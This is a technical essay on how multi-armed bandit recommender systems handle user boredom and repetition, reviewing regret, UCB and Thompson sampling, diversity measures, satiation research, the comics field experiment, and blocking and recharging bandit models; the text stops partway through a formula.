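# Boredom, repetition and variety in bandit recommender systems, and their effect on long-run user satisfaction

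## Recommendation as a bandit problem

A recommender system is software that picks what to show a person next, such as a song, film, headline or product. It can be built as a *bandit*, an algorithm that learns which options do well by trying them and recording the response. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payout rates has to find the best one while paying for every pull, and a music service faces a similar problem with a new listener. Bandit algorithms tend to find what works and then repeat it. This works well for slot machines, but people tire of things. Researchers call the fall in enjoyment from repeated exposure *satiation*, or boredom, and it can reduce the reward the algorithm is designed to maximize.

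### Arms, rewards and regret

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic model, in which an algorithm has K options, called *arms*, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a number, the *reward*. On a news site, the arms might be headlines, and the reward might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. An arm can also be a group of items or a whole recommendation strategy. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested bandits on people reading comics. Each arm was a comic series representing a genre, and the reward was the reader's rating from 1 to 9.

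The algorithm observes only the reward of the arm it picks, so it has to split its rounds between *exploration*, trying arms to find out how good they are, and *exploitation*, playing the arm that looks best so far. A *greedy policy* always picks the arm with the highest current expected reward and never explores deliberately. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how this can fail. Three arms succeed 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, and the algorithm starts with an estimate of 50 per cent for each. If it happens to try the worst arm first and gets two successes, that arm's estimate rises while the other two stay at 50. The greedy policy then keeps playing the worst arm, whose estimate settles near 70, and never tries the better arms. Real recommenders run the same risk. According to *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary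 Bandit Problems* (2026), the neural-network designs now common in the industry do not explore.

The usual yardstick for a bandit algorithm is *regret*, the reward it loses compared with a stated benchmark policy. In the basic model the benchmark is to play the best arm in every round. Write μ(a) for the average reward of arm a, μ* for the highest such average, and a_t for the arm picked in round t. Then

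$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

With the three arms above, an algorithm that plays the second arm in 50 of its 1,000 rounds and the third in 20 has a regret of 50 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.2 = 9 successes, out of the 900 expected from always playing the best arm.

### How UCB and Thompson sampling choose

Two families of algorithm are common. One is the *upper confidence bound* algorithm (UCB), which scores each arm by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average reward so far, then picks the arm with the highest score. In Slivkins's version the bonus is √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of times the algorithm has played the arm. The algorithm may therefore pick an arm because it has done well or because it has had few trials.

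*Thompson sampling* keeps a probability distribution for each arm over how good that arm might be. In every round it draws one random value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. For clicks, it only needs to store two counts per arm, successes and failures. In an example from Russo and colleagues, arms 1 and 2 have had a thousand trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 has had five trials with two successes. A greedy policy would very likely play arm 1 from then on. Thompson sampling plays arm 1 with probability 0.82, arm 2 practically never, and arm 3 with probability 0.18, which is also the probability, given the data, that arm 3 is the best.

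*Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system of this kind, which chooses thumbnail images for games and serves millions of users. According to the paper, large platforms usually update the counts in batches, every few hours. A change in a user's mood between two updates therefore cannot affect the choice.

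Both algorithms drop an inferior arm fairly quickly. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the uncertainty about an arm is much smaller than its shortfall from the best one, the algorithm can reliably tell the two apart and stops playing the worse one. By Slivkins's bound, an arm that falls short by Δ gets at most about 8 log T / Δ² plays over T rounds, so an arm that is worse by 0.2 gets fewer than 3,000 plays in a million rounds. In simulations by Russo and colleagues, Thompson sampling was playing the best of the three arms almost every time by the thousandth round.

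### What fixed rewards imply

All of this assumes that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, no matter how often or how recently the algorithm has played that arm.

No single round can earn more than μ*, the mean reward of the best arm, on average, so no sequence of T choices can earn more than Tμ*, and playing the best arm every time earns exactly that. Order makes no difference, since ten plays of A followed by ten of B earn the same on average as twenty plays that alternate between them. The best policy, ties aside, is therefore to play one arm forever. A learner with low regret has to come close to that policy, so its recommendations become more monotonous as it learns. Any variety early on comes from uncertainty about which arm is best.

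The assumption that an arm's rewards do not change with repetition is reasonable for the problems that gave rise to bandit theory. In Slivkins's news example each round brings a new visitor, and in the medical trial a new patient, so nobody meets the same arm twice. But a streaming service may choose for one person hundreds of times, and the assumption then implies that the fortieth play of a song pleases the listener as much as the first. Leqi and colleagues tested this assumption on their comics readers and found it false.

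A *contextual bandit* receives a description of the user before each choice, such as location or device, and learns which arm suits which description. But it treats each recommendation as a one-step decision, as *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) notes, and the best arm stays the same as long as the description does. If the description includes what the user has just heard, the algorithm can react to a stale song, but it still doesn't account for the benefit of holding a song back today so that it will be fresh tomorrow.

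### When a choice changes later rewards

This invented example shows the value of waiting before replaying a favourite song. Arm A is a favourite song that gives a reward of 10 after two or more rounds of rest, 5 after one round, and 0 if it was played in the previous round. Arm B is pleasant background music that always gives a reward of 4.

| Policy | Long-run reward per round |
|---|---|
| A every time | 0 |
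| B every time | 4 |
| Greedy (A, B, A, B, …) | 4.5 |
| Patient (A, B, B, A, B, B, …) | 6 |

The greedy policy goes back to A as soon as A's 5 beats B's 4, so A never recovers to 10. Regret is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark. Measured against the best single arm, B, the greedy policy has negative regret, even though it earns a quarter less than the patient policy.

What A will earn depends on how long it has rested, and that resting time is the *state*. A good state, in the account of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is a representation of the present situation that suffices for predicting what will follow from each action. A *Markov decision process* is the standard model built on this idea. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions (here the arms), a reward for each action in each state, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once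 the algorithm has acted. A choice now can therefore change what later choices earn. The goal is no longer the best arm but the best policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state so as to maximise a long-run total such as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

where r_t is the reward in round t and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much the future counts. With γ = 0 the best policy is the greedy one. With γ = 0.99 the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 100 rounds. Chen and colleagues treat the bandit as the special case with a single state, in which nothing the algorithm does can alter what the arms will pay.

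The state may also be internal to the user. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong et al., 2024) gives a toy model of boredom with video in which the state is the viewer's attention span. Each round, watch time equals the video's quality times the viewer's attention, and attention then becomes half its previous value plus that quality. If every video has quality 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then drops to 0.5, watch time falls immediately to 1, then to 0.75 and 0.625, and eventually settles at 0.5. A test that stopped after one round would miss a third of the eventual drop. Boredom in this model comes from poor videos rather than repeated ones, but the harm from repetition can also appear in later rounds.

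States solve the problem in principle, but modelling every recommender this way is difficult, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. With only five genres, the last ten recommendations can take 5¹⁰ forms, nearly ten million, and no single user will experience more than a small fraction of them. The system also can't observe boredom directly. Leqi and colleagues point out that recommenders of this kind usually assume that reward depends only on what the system can observe, such as the user's history, and leave out hidden states such as emotions. A model of boredom has to reduce the history to a small summary that, ideally, still reflects what the user feels.

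### Three meanings of diversity

The obvious remedy for monotony is variety, but "diversity" can mean at least three different quantities. Suppose a service has two comedies and a documentary to offer.

*List diversity* is how different from one another the items shown together are. The standard measure is the average dissimilarity over all pairs, which Reiter-Haas and Lex (2025), in *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use for news. For a list of n items, with d(i, j) for the distance between items i and j on a scale from 0 to 1,

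$$\text{list diversity} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j).$$

If the two comedies are 0.2 apart and each is 0.8 from the documentary, the average distance between items in the list is (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6. This average depends heavily on who defines the distance and how.

Variety over time concerns the order of recommendations across rounds. *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* (2019) describes the trouble as the same item coming back to the user over and over. A simple measure is the average gap between repeats. For an item that appears n times, first in round t₁ and last in round t_n,

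$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{t_n - t_1}{n-1}.$$

Suppose a recommender shows one item a night for six nights. If it repeats the order comedy 1, comedy 2, documentary, every item has a gap of 3. If it shows each item on two successive nights instead, every gap is 1, though the user has seen the same things equally often. Leqi and colleagues built their test on such a contrast, with one sequence that returned to each genre every fifth comic and another that showed ten comics of a genre in a row. The shortest gap is worth checking as well as the mean, because the mean hides bunching. An item shown in rounds 1, 2 and 9 has the same mean gap as one shown in rounds 1, 5 and 9.

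*Consumption diversity* is how varied the items are that a user actually consumes over a period. One measure is Shannon entropy. If p_c is the share of a user's consumption that falls in category c,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

A viewer who watches two comedies and one documentary has category shares of 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of 0.92 bits. Three comedies would give 0 bits, and one item from each of three categories would give 1.58. The survey *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023) instead applies the formula to the items in all users' lists together, which shows whether a system promotes the same few popular items to everybody. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) uses variance instead of entropy and separates diversity within a user from diversity between users. This separation is needed because if half the audience watches only comedies and the other half only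 documentaries, total consumption looks varied even though each viewer watches a single category.

List diversity can be fairly high while the gap between repeats and consumption entropy are both at their minimum. Suppose a system offers the same three titles side by side every evening for a week to someone who only ever picks the comedies. List diversity is 0.6 each night, the gap between repeats is as short as possible, and consumption entropy is zero. A finding that "diversity helps" is therefore hard to use without knowing which of these quantities the researchers changed. A higher value is not always better for any of them. Reiter-Haas and Lex warn that maximum and optimal diversity tend to differ a great deal, since someone who dislikes sport gains nothing from general sports coverage.

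### Engagement, satisfaction and retention

The outcome that variety is supposed to improve is also loosely defined. *Engagement* is what users do with recommendations, measured in clicks, plays or minutes watched. *Stated satisfaction* is how satisfied users say they are when asked. *Retention* is the share of users who are still active or subscribed after a given time. A bandit optimizes whichever measure its designers choose as the reward. In practice this is usually engagement, because a click arrives in seconds while retention takes weeks or months to observe.

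Clickbait is the most visible case of engagement without satisfaction, because users click before they are disappointed. Dean and colleagues list it among the known side effects of recommender systems, along with addiction, which may well keep both usage and retention high without satisfying users.

Two measures of satisfaction may disagree. In the 2023 comics study, Leqi and colleagues added up each reader's ratings over 50 comics and afterwards asked whether the sequence had captured the reader's preferences well. UCB received about 324 rating points per reader, and 75 per cent of its readers (30 of 40) answered yes. A mostly greedy algorithm that picked a random genre one time in ten received fewer points, about 308, but 80 per cent of its readers (33 of 41) answered yes. The groups were small and Leqi and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory, so it doesn't support a ranking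 of the algorithms, but it does give a reason to use both measures.

Poor retention can inflate other averages, because users who leave are no longer counted in them. Suppose a service has a hundred users, and half rate it 8 and half rate it 4, for an average of 6. If boredom drives out everyone who rated it 4, the average rises to 8 even though the service has lost half its users.

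## How enjoyment changes with repetition

Whether a recommender should space out its best items depends on how fast people tire of them and how fast the boredom wears off. Psychologists have studied both since the 1960s, mostly with food, music and pictures. More recently, computer scientists have looked for the same effects in the logs of music and video services, but the results are less clear.

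### Satiation and recovery

Psychologists also call satiation *hedonic decline*. *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline* (Galak and Redden, 2018) sorts its causes into physiological feedback, perceptual changes and self-reflection. *Desire over Time* (Redden, 2015) illustrates a similar scheme with a restaurant meal. The first few bites dull the response to the taste. Later the body signals that it has had enough. A week later, the thought of ordering the same dish there again makes it less appealing. Physiological feedback plays no part in tiring of a song, so a media recommender has to deal mainly with perceptual changes and self-reflection.

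Self-reflection is easy to manipulate. In one experiment that Redden describes, people heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times. Three weeks later their enjoyment had hardly recovered, unless the researchers first asked them to recall other artists they had heard in the meantime, in which case they enjoyed the song as much as ever. In another, everyone ate the same jellybeans, but people tired of them more slowly when the labels named the flavours, such as cherry or lemon, than when the labels just read "jellybean". Kim (2023) likewise traced differences in hedonic decline to people's beliefs about how much they had consumed. If this carries over to media, boredom could depend on how a service labels its items as well as on which items it chooses.

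The speed of recovery varies widely. People who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks showed no satiation, so a week of rest was enough, whereas three weeks were not enough for the favourite song. Satiation also spreads to similar things. After eating a food, people like it much less, and their liking also falls for other foods with the same flavour, texture, shape or smell. A bandit whose arms are single songs would not account for this, and resting one song does little good if the next one sounds the same.

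People misjudge their own satiation in both directions. They enjoy a massage for longer if it has breaks, yet they choose to have it without them, and they tend to return to a favourite too soon. But Redden reports that people also overestimate how much one more helping of a favourite will bore them. A recommender therefore can't rely on users' requests alone to space repeats. It also can't assume that everyone's enjoyment declines at the same rate. In *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (2022), Galak, Kim and Redden found that enjoyment stayed flat for some people, fell steadily for others and dropped early on for a third group.

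Variety slows satiation, but Redden points out that it has drawbacks. Someone bored with a favourite restaurant has to go to one they like less. Variety can also increase consumption without improving it. People ate over 40 per cent more at a four-course meal when each course was a different food. A service that measured only consumption would count this increase as a success.

### McAlister's inventory model

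Marketing researchers faced the same problem in explaining why shoppers switch brands. In a 1972 experiment, people chose their stated favourite soft drink only about half the time, and the researchers attributed the other choices to chance. McAlister (1981), in *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior*, argued that much of this switching is predictable from what a person has recently consumed.

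In the model, a drink is a bundle of attributes such as sweetness, calories and carbonation. Each person carries an "inventory" of every attribute, which rises with each drink and shrinks between drinks as the body processes it or the memory fades. If I is today's inventory of an attribute and x the amount in today's drink, tomorrow's inventory is λ(I + x), where λ is the share that survives the day. The attribute contributes

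$$P = -w\,(I + x - x^*)^2$$

to the appeal of a drink, where x* is the person's ideal inventory and w is the importance of the attribute. The appeal peaks when the drink brings the inventory exactly to the ideal.

In McAlister's illustration, a Coke contains 9 units of caffeine, and half the inventory remains after each day. Suppose only caffeine counts, with an ideal of 10 and a weight of 1. On Monday, with an empty inventory, a Coke scores −1 and a caffeine-free drink −100. After Cokes on Monday and Tuesday, the inventory on Wednesday is 6.75, so a Coke scores −33 and the caffeine-free drink about −11. The person switches to the caffeine-free drink on Wednesday, although neither their tastes nor the drinks have changed. By Thursday the inventory has fallen enough for Coke to score higher again.

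McAlister tested the model on 36 business students, who kept soft-drink diaries and ranked ten brands twice a week over 81 days in 1978. McAlister fitted the model to the first 50 days and tested it on the last 30. It predicted the students' choices better than a version that ignored past drinks, even though λ was set to one half for every person and attribute. The sample was small and narrow, but models of boredom still commonly include a stock that grows with consumption and shrinks with rest.

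McAlister also distinguishes this kind of switching from exploration. In earlier experiments with unfamiliar products, people first tried the options systematically and later alternated among the few they liked. Bandit exploration resembles the early phase, but it declines just when a person would begin to alternate.

### Liking that grows with exposure

Repetition can also raise enjoyment, an effect called *sensitization* in the recommender literature. The best-known example is the *mere exposure effect*, in which people come to like something more simply because they have encountered it before. Redden recounts a study in which people ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week. They expected to like it less by the end but came to like it more.

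Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, combined 268 curves from 81 articles on repeated exposure. On the whole, liking rose with the number of exposures n and then fell, an inverted U. A curve of this kind has the form

$$\text{liking} = a + bn - cn^2,$$

with b and c both positive, and it peaks at n = b/(2c). If b is 0.4 and c is 0.02, for example, liking rises until the tenth exposure and is back where it started by the twentieth. The pattern depended on the material and on how researchers ran the experiment. Visual stimuli produced the inverted U but sounds did not, and neither did exposures lasting between ten seconds and a minute.

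The rising part of the curve means that a poor response to a new item may improve with a second or third showing. A bandit that drops an arm after a few bad results would never record that improvement. Familiar favourites are already past that stage, so further repetition is more likely to reduce users' enjoyment of them.

### When people return to an item

Researchers decide when repetitions occur in laboratory studies, but activity logs record repetitions that people chose, and these look very different. In *The Dynamics of Repeat Consumption*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2014) studied what people came back to on YouTube, Wikipedia, Google Maps and two location-sharing services. They ran each history through a simulated cache, a small memory with room for a few items, and counted how often the next item was already in it. Repeats were clustered in time far more than in shuffled histories.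 Radio playlists, which they used for comparison, showed the opposite pattern, presumably because stations avoid playing the same song twice in quick succession.

To predict the next repeat, Anderson and colleagues assumed that a user copies an earlier choice, and they gave a choice made j steps ago the weight w(j). An item consumed 2, 5 and 8 steps ago therefore scores w(2) + w(5) + w(8), and the probability that it is repeated next is that score divided by the total for all items. This recency model predicted behaviour better than one that gave each item a fixed quality, and adding quality to it improved the predictions only slightly. Anderson and colleagues found no evidence of satiation in any of their data.

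Repeats in usage logs contradict the laboratory findings less directly than they seem to. Opening a Wikipedia page three times in an afternoon is little evidence of enjoyment. More importantly, people who are bored with a song play something else, so the repeats in a log are mostly the ones they wanted. A recommender that imposes a repeat may do so before the listener is ready to hear the song again.

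In logs, the gaps between a person's returns to an item tend to lengthen before the person abandons it for good. This looks like boredom, but *Modeling User Consumption Sequences* (Benson, Kumar and Tomkins, 2016) showed that boredom isn't needed to explain it. The paper's model produces both the lengthening gaps and the abandonment without including boredom or a preset lifetime for an item.

Anderson's copying rule illustrates how this can happen. Suppose a listener happens not to play a song for a few days. The song moves further back in the listening history, so the listener is less likely to copy it and the next gap is probably longer. Some songs will drop out entirely after a chance run of long gaps. Anyone who looks back at the abandoned songs will then find widening gaps before the last play, because the songs that happened to have such gaps are the ones that dropped out.

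Kapoor (2014), in *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention*, and Kapoor, Subbian and colleagues (2015), in *Just in Time Recommendations*, took boredom as their starting point. In their model, a listener is in one of two hidden states towards each item. In the sensitization state the listener is highly engaged and the gaps between plays are short, while in the boredom state the gaps are long. Given gaps of 1, 1, 2, 9, 14, 1 and 2 days, for instance, the model would probably infer engagement, then boredom, then renewed engagement.

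This is a *hidden semi-Markov model*. "Hidden" means that the algorithm has to infer the state from the gaps. "Semi-Markov" means that the chance of leaving a state can depend on how long the state has lasted, whereas in an ordinary Markov model it is the same at every step. Boredom can therefore be unlikely to lift on the first day and likely to lift after a month. A recommender can use the inferred state to hold an item back until interest is due to return. On listening histories from the music site Last.fm, Kapoor found that the model predicted return times better than existing methods and improved recommendations.

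The objection from Benson and colleagues applies to the labels here, since the only evidence of boredom is a long gap in listening, which a holiday or a new album could also cause. But the predictions don't depend on the labels. If a listener is likely to return to a song after three weeks, it makes sense to recommend it then, whatever caused the gap.

Later work on music has the advantage of recording skips. Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, analysed about 11 million interactions by 40,600 users of the streaming service Deezer. They counted 30 seconds or more as a play and anything shorter as a skip. The estimated probability that a user would play a song again instead of skipping it rose until about the tenth play and then declined. Deezer's earlier work on newly released songs had found the same inverted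 U, but Montoya and colleagues had not found it for sounds.

Some of the rise in enjoyment may be a selection effect. People who dislike a song give up after a play or two, so those who reach the tenth play like it more on average than those who heard it once. The decline is harder to explain this way, because the remaining listeners should like the song more and more, yet skips still increase.

Time since the last play had a less regular effect. Listeners were unlikely to skip a song they had just heard, probably because they had it on a loop, and were again less likely to skip it about 24 hours later. A song's appeal thus depends on daily routine and short bursts of enthusiasm as well as on rest. Sguerra and colleagues used these probabilities to decide how much weight a recommender should give to each play. On the Deezer data, the share of held-back songs that appeared in its top ten rose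 from 2.39 per cent with plain play counts to 2.47 per cent, a small but statistically significant gain.

### Similar videos in quick succession

*CIRS* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined repetition of a kind of content rather than a single item. The study used 34.2 million views by 7,176 users of the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, from one week in August 2020. Each video had one to four of 31 category tags. The study used the share of the video that a user watched and the time they spent in its comments section as signs of satisfaction.

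Gao and colleagues grouped the views by how many videos with the same tag the user had watched within an hour, and separately by how long ago the user had last watched one. Both measures were lower when similar videos were more frequent or closer together. The researchers took this as proof that overexposure reduces satisfaction, and used it to justify a simulated user who quits when bored.

The study is observational, and the pattern could arise without any boredom. A user who watches 50 videos with the same tag in an hour can spend an average of at most 72 seconds on each. Someone who flicks through videos quickly will therefore have short watch times, many similar videos in the hour and short intervals between them. In that case the short watch times cause the high exposure, not the other way round.

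The averages also combine different users at different points in their sessions. Users who see dozens of similar videos in an hour may be impatient by nature or near the end of a long session. The recommender also chose the videos, and if it shows its best matches first, the later ones in a run will be worse. Gao and colleagues defend the result by noting that even the smallest group contained more than 31,000 views. That rules out chance, but not these explanations. Comparing each user only with themselves would account for differences between people. Separating boredom from the other explanations requires randomly assigning some users to see similar videos together and others to see them apart.

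### The comics experiment

For their comics study, Leqi and colleagues recruited US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to one of seven ways of choosing what to read. Of the 360 who finished, 316 passed the attention checks, which asked questions such as how many characters a comic contained. Each person read 50 comics, spending at least ten seconds on each and finishing in under half an hour. The comics came from five genres: family, office, gag, conservative political and liberal political humour.

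Two of the seven conditions used a fixed sequence, either rotating through the genres (CYCLE, 40 people) or showing each genre in a block of ten (REPEAT, 38 people). The comics within a genre always came in the same order, so both groups read the same 50 comics and only the arrangement differed. If each genre's appeal were fixed, its average rating should have been about the same in both groups.

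The table gives the average rating (out of 9) in rotation minus the average in blocks. Light readers read comics less often than daily, and heavy readers read them every day.

| Genre | All readers | Light readers | Heavy readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal political | +0.57 | +1.48 | −0.66 |
| Conservative political | +0.45 | +1.27 | −0.69 |
| Family | +0.29 | +0.78 | −0.39 |
| Gag | +0.13 | +0.64 | −0.56 |
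| Office | +0.05 | +0.55 | −0.65 |

Among all readers, rotation scored significantly higher in the political and family genres, with no significant difference in the other two. In all five genres, light readers preferred rotation and heavy readers preferred blocks. Leqi and colleagues suggest that light readers may still be exploring their interests, or that the two groups tire at different rates.

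The statistics are weaker than they look, because Leqi and colleagues accepted a 10 per cent chance of at least one false positive among the five tests, rather than the more usual 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the result for the family genre is no longer significant, because its p-value of 0.025 would have to be below about 0.017.

Their confidence intervals are probably also too narrow. They calculated the intervals by resampling single ratings instead of whole readers, which treats ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people. But a generous reader gives higher ratings on all ten. Their p-values should avoid this problem, since they say they reshuffled whole readers between the groups. Yet the p-values match the narrow intervals almost exactly, which is odd if each reader's ratings tend to be high or low together.

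Readers' total ratings averaged 316.5 points in rotation and 301.6 in blocks. The paper labels the ranges around these averages confidence intervals, but they are far too wide to describe an average over 40 people. They instead imply that most readers fell within about 100 points of their group's average. By a rough estimate, the standard error of the 15-point difference is therefore about 12 points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly one time in four.

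The light readers' result holds up better under this check. They rated each comic an average of 0.94 points higher with rotation than with blocks, a difference of nearly three standard errors if their ratings vary as much as everyone else's. Heavy readers rated comics an average of 0.59 points higher with blocks, a difference of only about one and a half standard errors. The subgroups are small, with 23 and 22 light readers and 17 and 16 heavy readers in the two conditions. The agreement across five genres is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people rated all five. A few unusually generous raters among the 16 heavy readers in the blocks group could have produced the preference for blocks in every genre.

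The way the gap between the two sequences changed during the session supports this reading. Among light readers it widened, as expected if blocks were boring them. Among heavy readers it stayed roughly constant, as expected if the two groups had simply differed from the start.

The differences between genres could also come from when in the session readers saw each one. In blocks, readers saw all of one genre at the start and all of another at the end, while in rotation every genre was spread over the whole half hour. If readers tired of comics in general, and ratings fell by 0.02 points with each comic read, the last genre would score 0.36 points higher in rotation than in blocks and the first genre 0.36 points lower, even if nobody had tired of any particular genre. Because REPEAT always used the same order of genres, its design can't separate general fatigue from boredom with a genre for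 each individual genre.

Both groups read 50 comics, though, so general tiredness of this kind would cancel out over the whole session. It can't explain why none of the five differences among all readers was negative. The comparison of totals is therefore the better test of boredom with a genre, but its standard error is 12 points. Tiredness would still violate the bandit assumption of fixed rewards, but rearranging the genres would not prevent it.

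In the rotation group, 77.5 per cent of readers (31 of 40) said the sequence had captured their preferences well, compared with 63.2 per cent in the blocks group (24 of 38) and 81.1 per cent of those who had picked the genre of each comic themselves (60 of 74). Only the blocks group differed significantly from the self-selecting readers. Readers in the blocks group were also the worst at remembering whether they had given a comic a good rating, with 58 per cent of answers correct, compared with 69 to 77 per cent in the other groups.

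Rotation was not clearly the best policy. *Explore-then-commit*, an algorithm that tries each arm for a while and then plays only the one that did best, had the highest average total, at 324.5 points. With the settings in this experiment, it sampled genres for six comics and showed a single genre for the other 44. Its readers were about as satisfied in hindsight as those in rotation, at 76.9 per cent. Its eight-point lead over rotation could easily be due to chance, but such a repetitive algorithm should have done badly if boredom had been the main influence on ratings.

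The likely reason is the drawback of variety that Redden describes. Rotation showed every genre equally often, including those the reader disliked, so for a reader with one favourite, 40 of the 50 comics came from other genres. A better alternative to explore-then-commit would have rotated among each reader's two or three favourite genres. No algorithm in the experiment was designed to do that, but the readers who chose for themselves were free to, and they averaged 319.4 points.

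## Rewards that recover while an item rests

The simplest way to model boredom in a bandit is to let an arm's reward depend only on how long the arm has rested. The algorithm then needs just one number per arm from the user's history, the *gap* τ since the arm's last play, where τ = 1 means the arm was played in the previous round. Since 2018, theorists have worked out how well an algorithm can do under this assumption for recovery curves of several shapes.

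Rewards can also fall with use and never recover. Levine, Crammer and Mannor studied this case in *Rotting Bandits* (2017), where an arm's expected reward depends on how many times the algorithm has played it. A riddle is a reasonable example, since people still remember the answer a month later. If the algorithm knows how each arm will decline, the greedy policy is the best one, because resting an arm never improves it. This policy switches arms only when repeated plays have lowered the current arm's expected reward below another's.

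When an arm's reward recovers, the algorithm can benefit from waiting before playing it again. An arm is called *rested* if it changes only when the algorithm plays it, and *restless* if it changes regardless of what the algorithm does. Cella and Cesa-Bianchi (2019), in *Stochastic Bandits with Delay-Dependent Payoffs*, point out that recovering arms are neither, because playing an arm and leaving it alone change its reward in different ways.

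### Items that need a fixed rest

*Blocking Bandits* (Basu, Sen and colleagues, 2019) models recovery as all or nothing. After each play, an arm is unavailable for a fixed number of rounds, then returns at full value. In the paper's example, arm 1 gives a reward of 1/2 and is always available, while arms 2 and 3 each give a reward of 1 but can be played only once every four rounds. Playing only arm 1 averages 0.5 per round, while the cycle 3-1-2-1 averages (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75.

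Basu and colleagues use the example to argue that order matters, because the cycle 3-2-1 leaves nothing to play in the fourth round. By their definition, though, arm 1 is available in that round, and 3-2-1-1 also earns 0.75. Order would matter if arm 1 needed a round of rest too, because the fourth round would then be empty and the cycle would earn only 0.625.

Another example in the paper shows how much the greedy policy can lose by playing the best items too close together. Items 1 and 2 each give a reward of 1 and need three rounds of rest between plays. Item 3 gives slightly less, say 0.99, and needs one round of rest. The greedy policy plays items 1, 2 and 3 in turn and then has no rested item for the fourth round, so its average reward is about 0.75 per round. The cycle 1-3-2-3 always has a rested item to play, and its average reward is almost 1.

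Finding the best order is hard even when every reward and delay is known. The state is the list of every item's remaining wait, and with 20 items that each return after ten rounds, there can be up to 10²⁰ such lists. Basu and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist, because the problem is at least as hard as *pinwheel scheduling*, in which a single machine must serve several tasks, each at least once in every set number of rounds. Tasks due every 2, 4 and 4 rounds can be served in the repeating order 1-2-1-3. Tasks due every 2, 3 and 6 rounds also add up to one per round, but no schedule can serve them, because a task that takes every second round must collide with one that takes every third.

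If each task is an arm that has a reward of 1, a recommender can get that reward in every round only if a valid schedule exists. A fast algorithm for finding the best sequence of recommendations would therefore also solve the scheduling puzzle quickly, which would contradict a widely held assumption in complexity theory. Cella and Cesa-Bianchi reach a similar result for gradual recovery, using a puzzle about machine maintenance.

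Despite these difficulties, the greedy policy earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible total in the long run. The proof compares it with a ceiling that ignores collisions. An arm that returns after D rounds can fill at most 1/D of the schedule. The greedy policy gives the best arm that full share, gives the next arm at least its own 1/D of what remains, and so on down the list. The share of rounds that it leaves empty is therefore at most

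$$\left(1-\frac{1}{D_1}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{D_2}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{1}{D_n}\right).$$

When the arms together are just enough to fill the schedule, this product is largest if all n of them have a delay of n. It then equals (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, about 37 per cent, as n grows. The bound is probably pessimistic, because the greedy policy is optimal when delays are equal, and the worst case in the paper is the one above, at about 75 per cent.

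An algorithm that doesn't know the rewards can apply UCB to whichever arms are available. Blocking helps it learn, because it has to try other arms whenever the best one is resting. Basu and colleagues call this *free exploration*. The regret of their UCB version grows only with log T, but they measure it against the greedy policy rather than the best schedule. In some of their simulations the regret was negative and kept falling, because an early mistake had locked the algorithm into a better cycle than the greedy one.

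They also ran it on 70 jokes from a public dataset, each with at least 15,000 ratings. The simulation drew each rating at random from the joke's recorded ratings and added delays that weren't in the data, so it doesn't show that people tire of a joke or regain interest after a break.

### Gradual recovery

Boredom presumably wears off gradually. In *Recharging Bandits* (2018), Kleinberg and Immorlica assumed that an arm's reward is a *concave* function of the number of rounds since it was last played, meaning that each extra round of rest adds no more than the one before. Even spacing is best for any single arm played a fixed number of times over a fixed period. For instance, if the reward after a gap of τ rounds is √τ, gaps of 3 and 5 rounds earn 1.73 + 2.24 = 3.97, while two gaps of 4 earn 4.

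The planning problem therefore reduces to deciding how often to play each arm. According to *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* (Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai, 2022), Kleinberg and Immorlica first compute the best frequency for each arm as if no two arms could ever be due at the same time. They then give each arm a series of points on a line, spaced to match its frequency and shifted by a random amount, and play the arms in the order of their points. Combined with some exhaustive search, this method gets within any chosen fraction ε of the best possible total reward.

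Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2021) note in *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* that the running time is doubly exponential in 1/ε, so greater precision takes far more computation. The greedy policy takes little computation, and under concave recovery it is guaranteed to earn at least half of the best possible total reward.

Cella and Cesa-Bianchi had music streaming in mind, with genres as arms. Each genre i has a baseline reward μ_i and a recovery time d_i, and its expected reward at gap τ is

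$$\mu_i(\tau) = \begin{cases}(1-f(\tau))\,\mu_i & \text{if } \tau \le d_i\\ \mu_i & \text{if } \tau > d_i,\end{cases}$$

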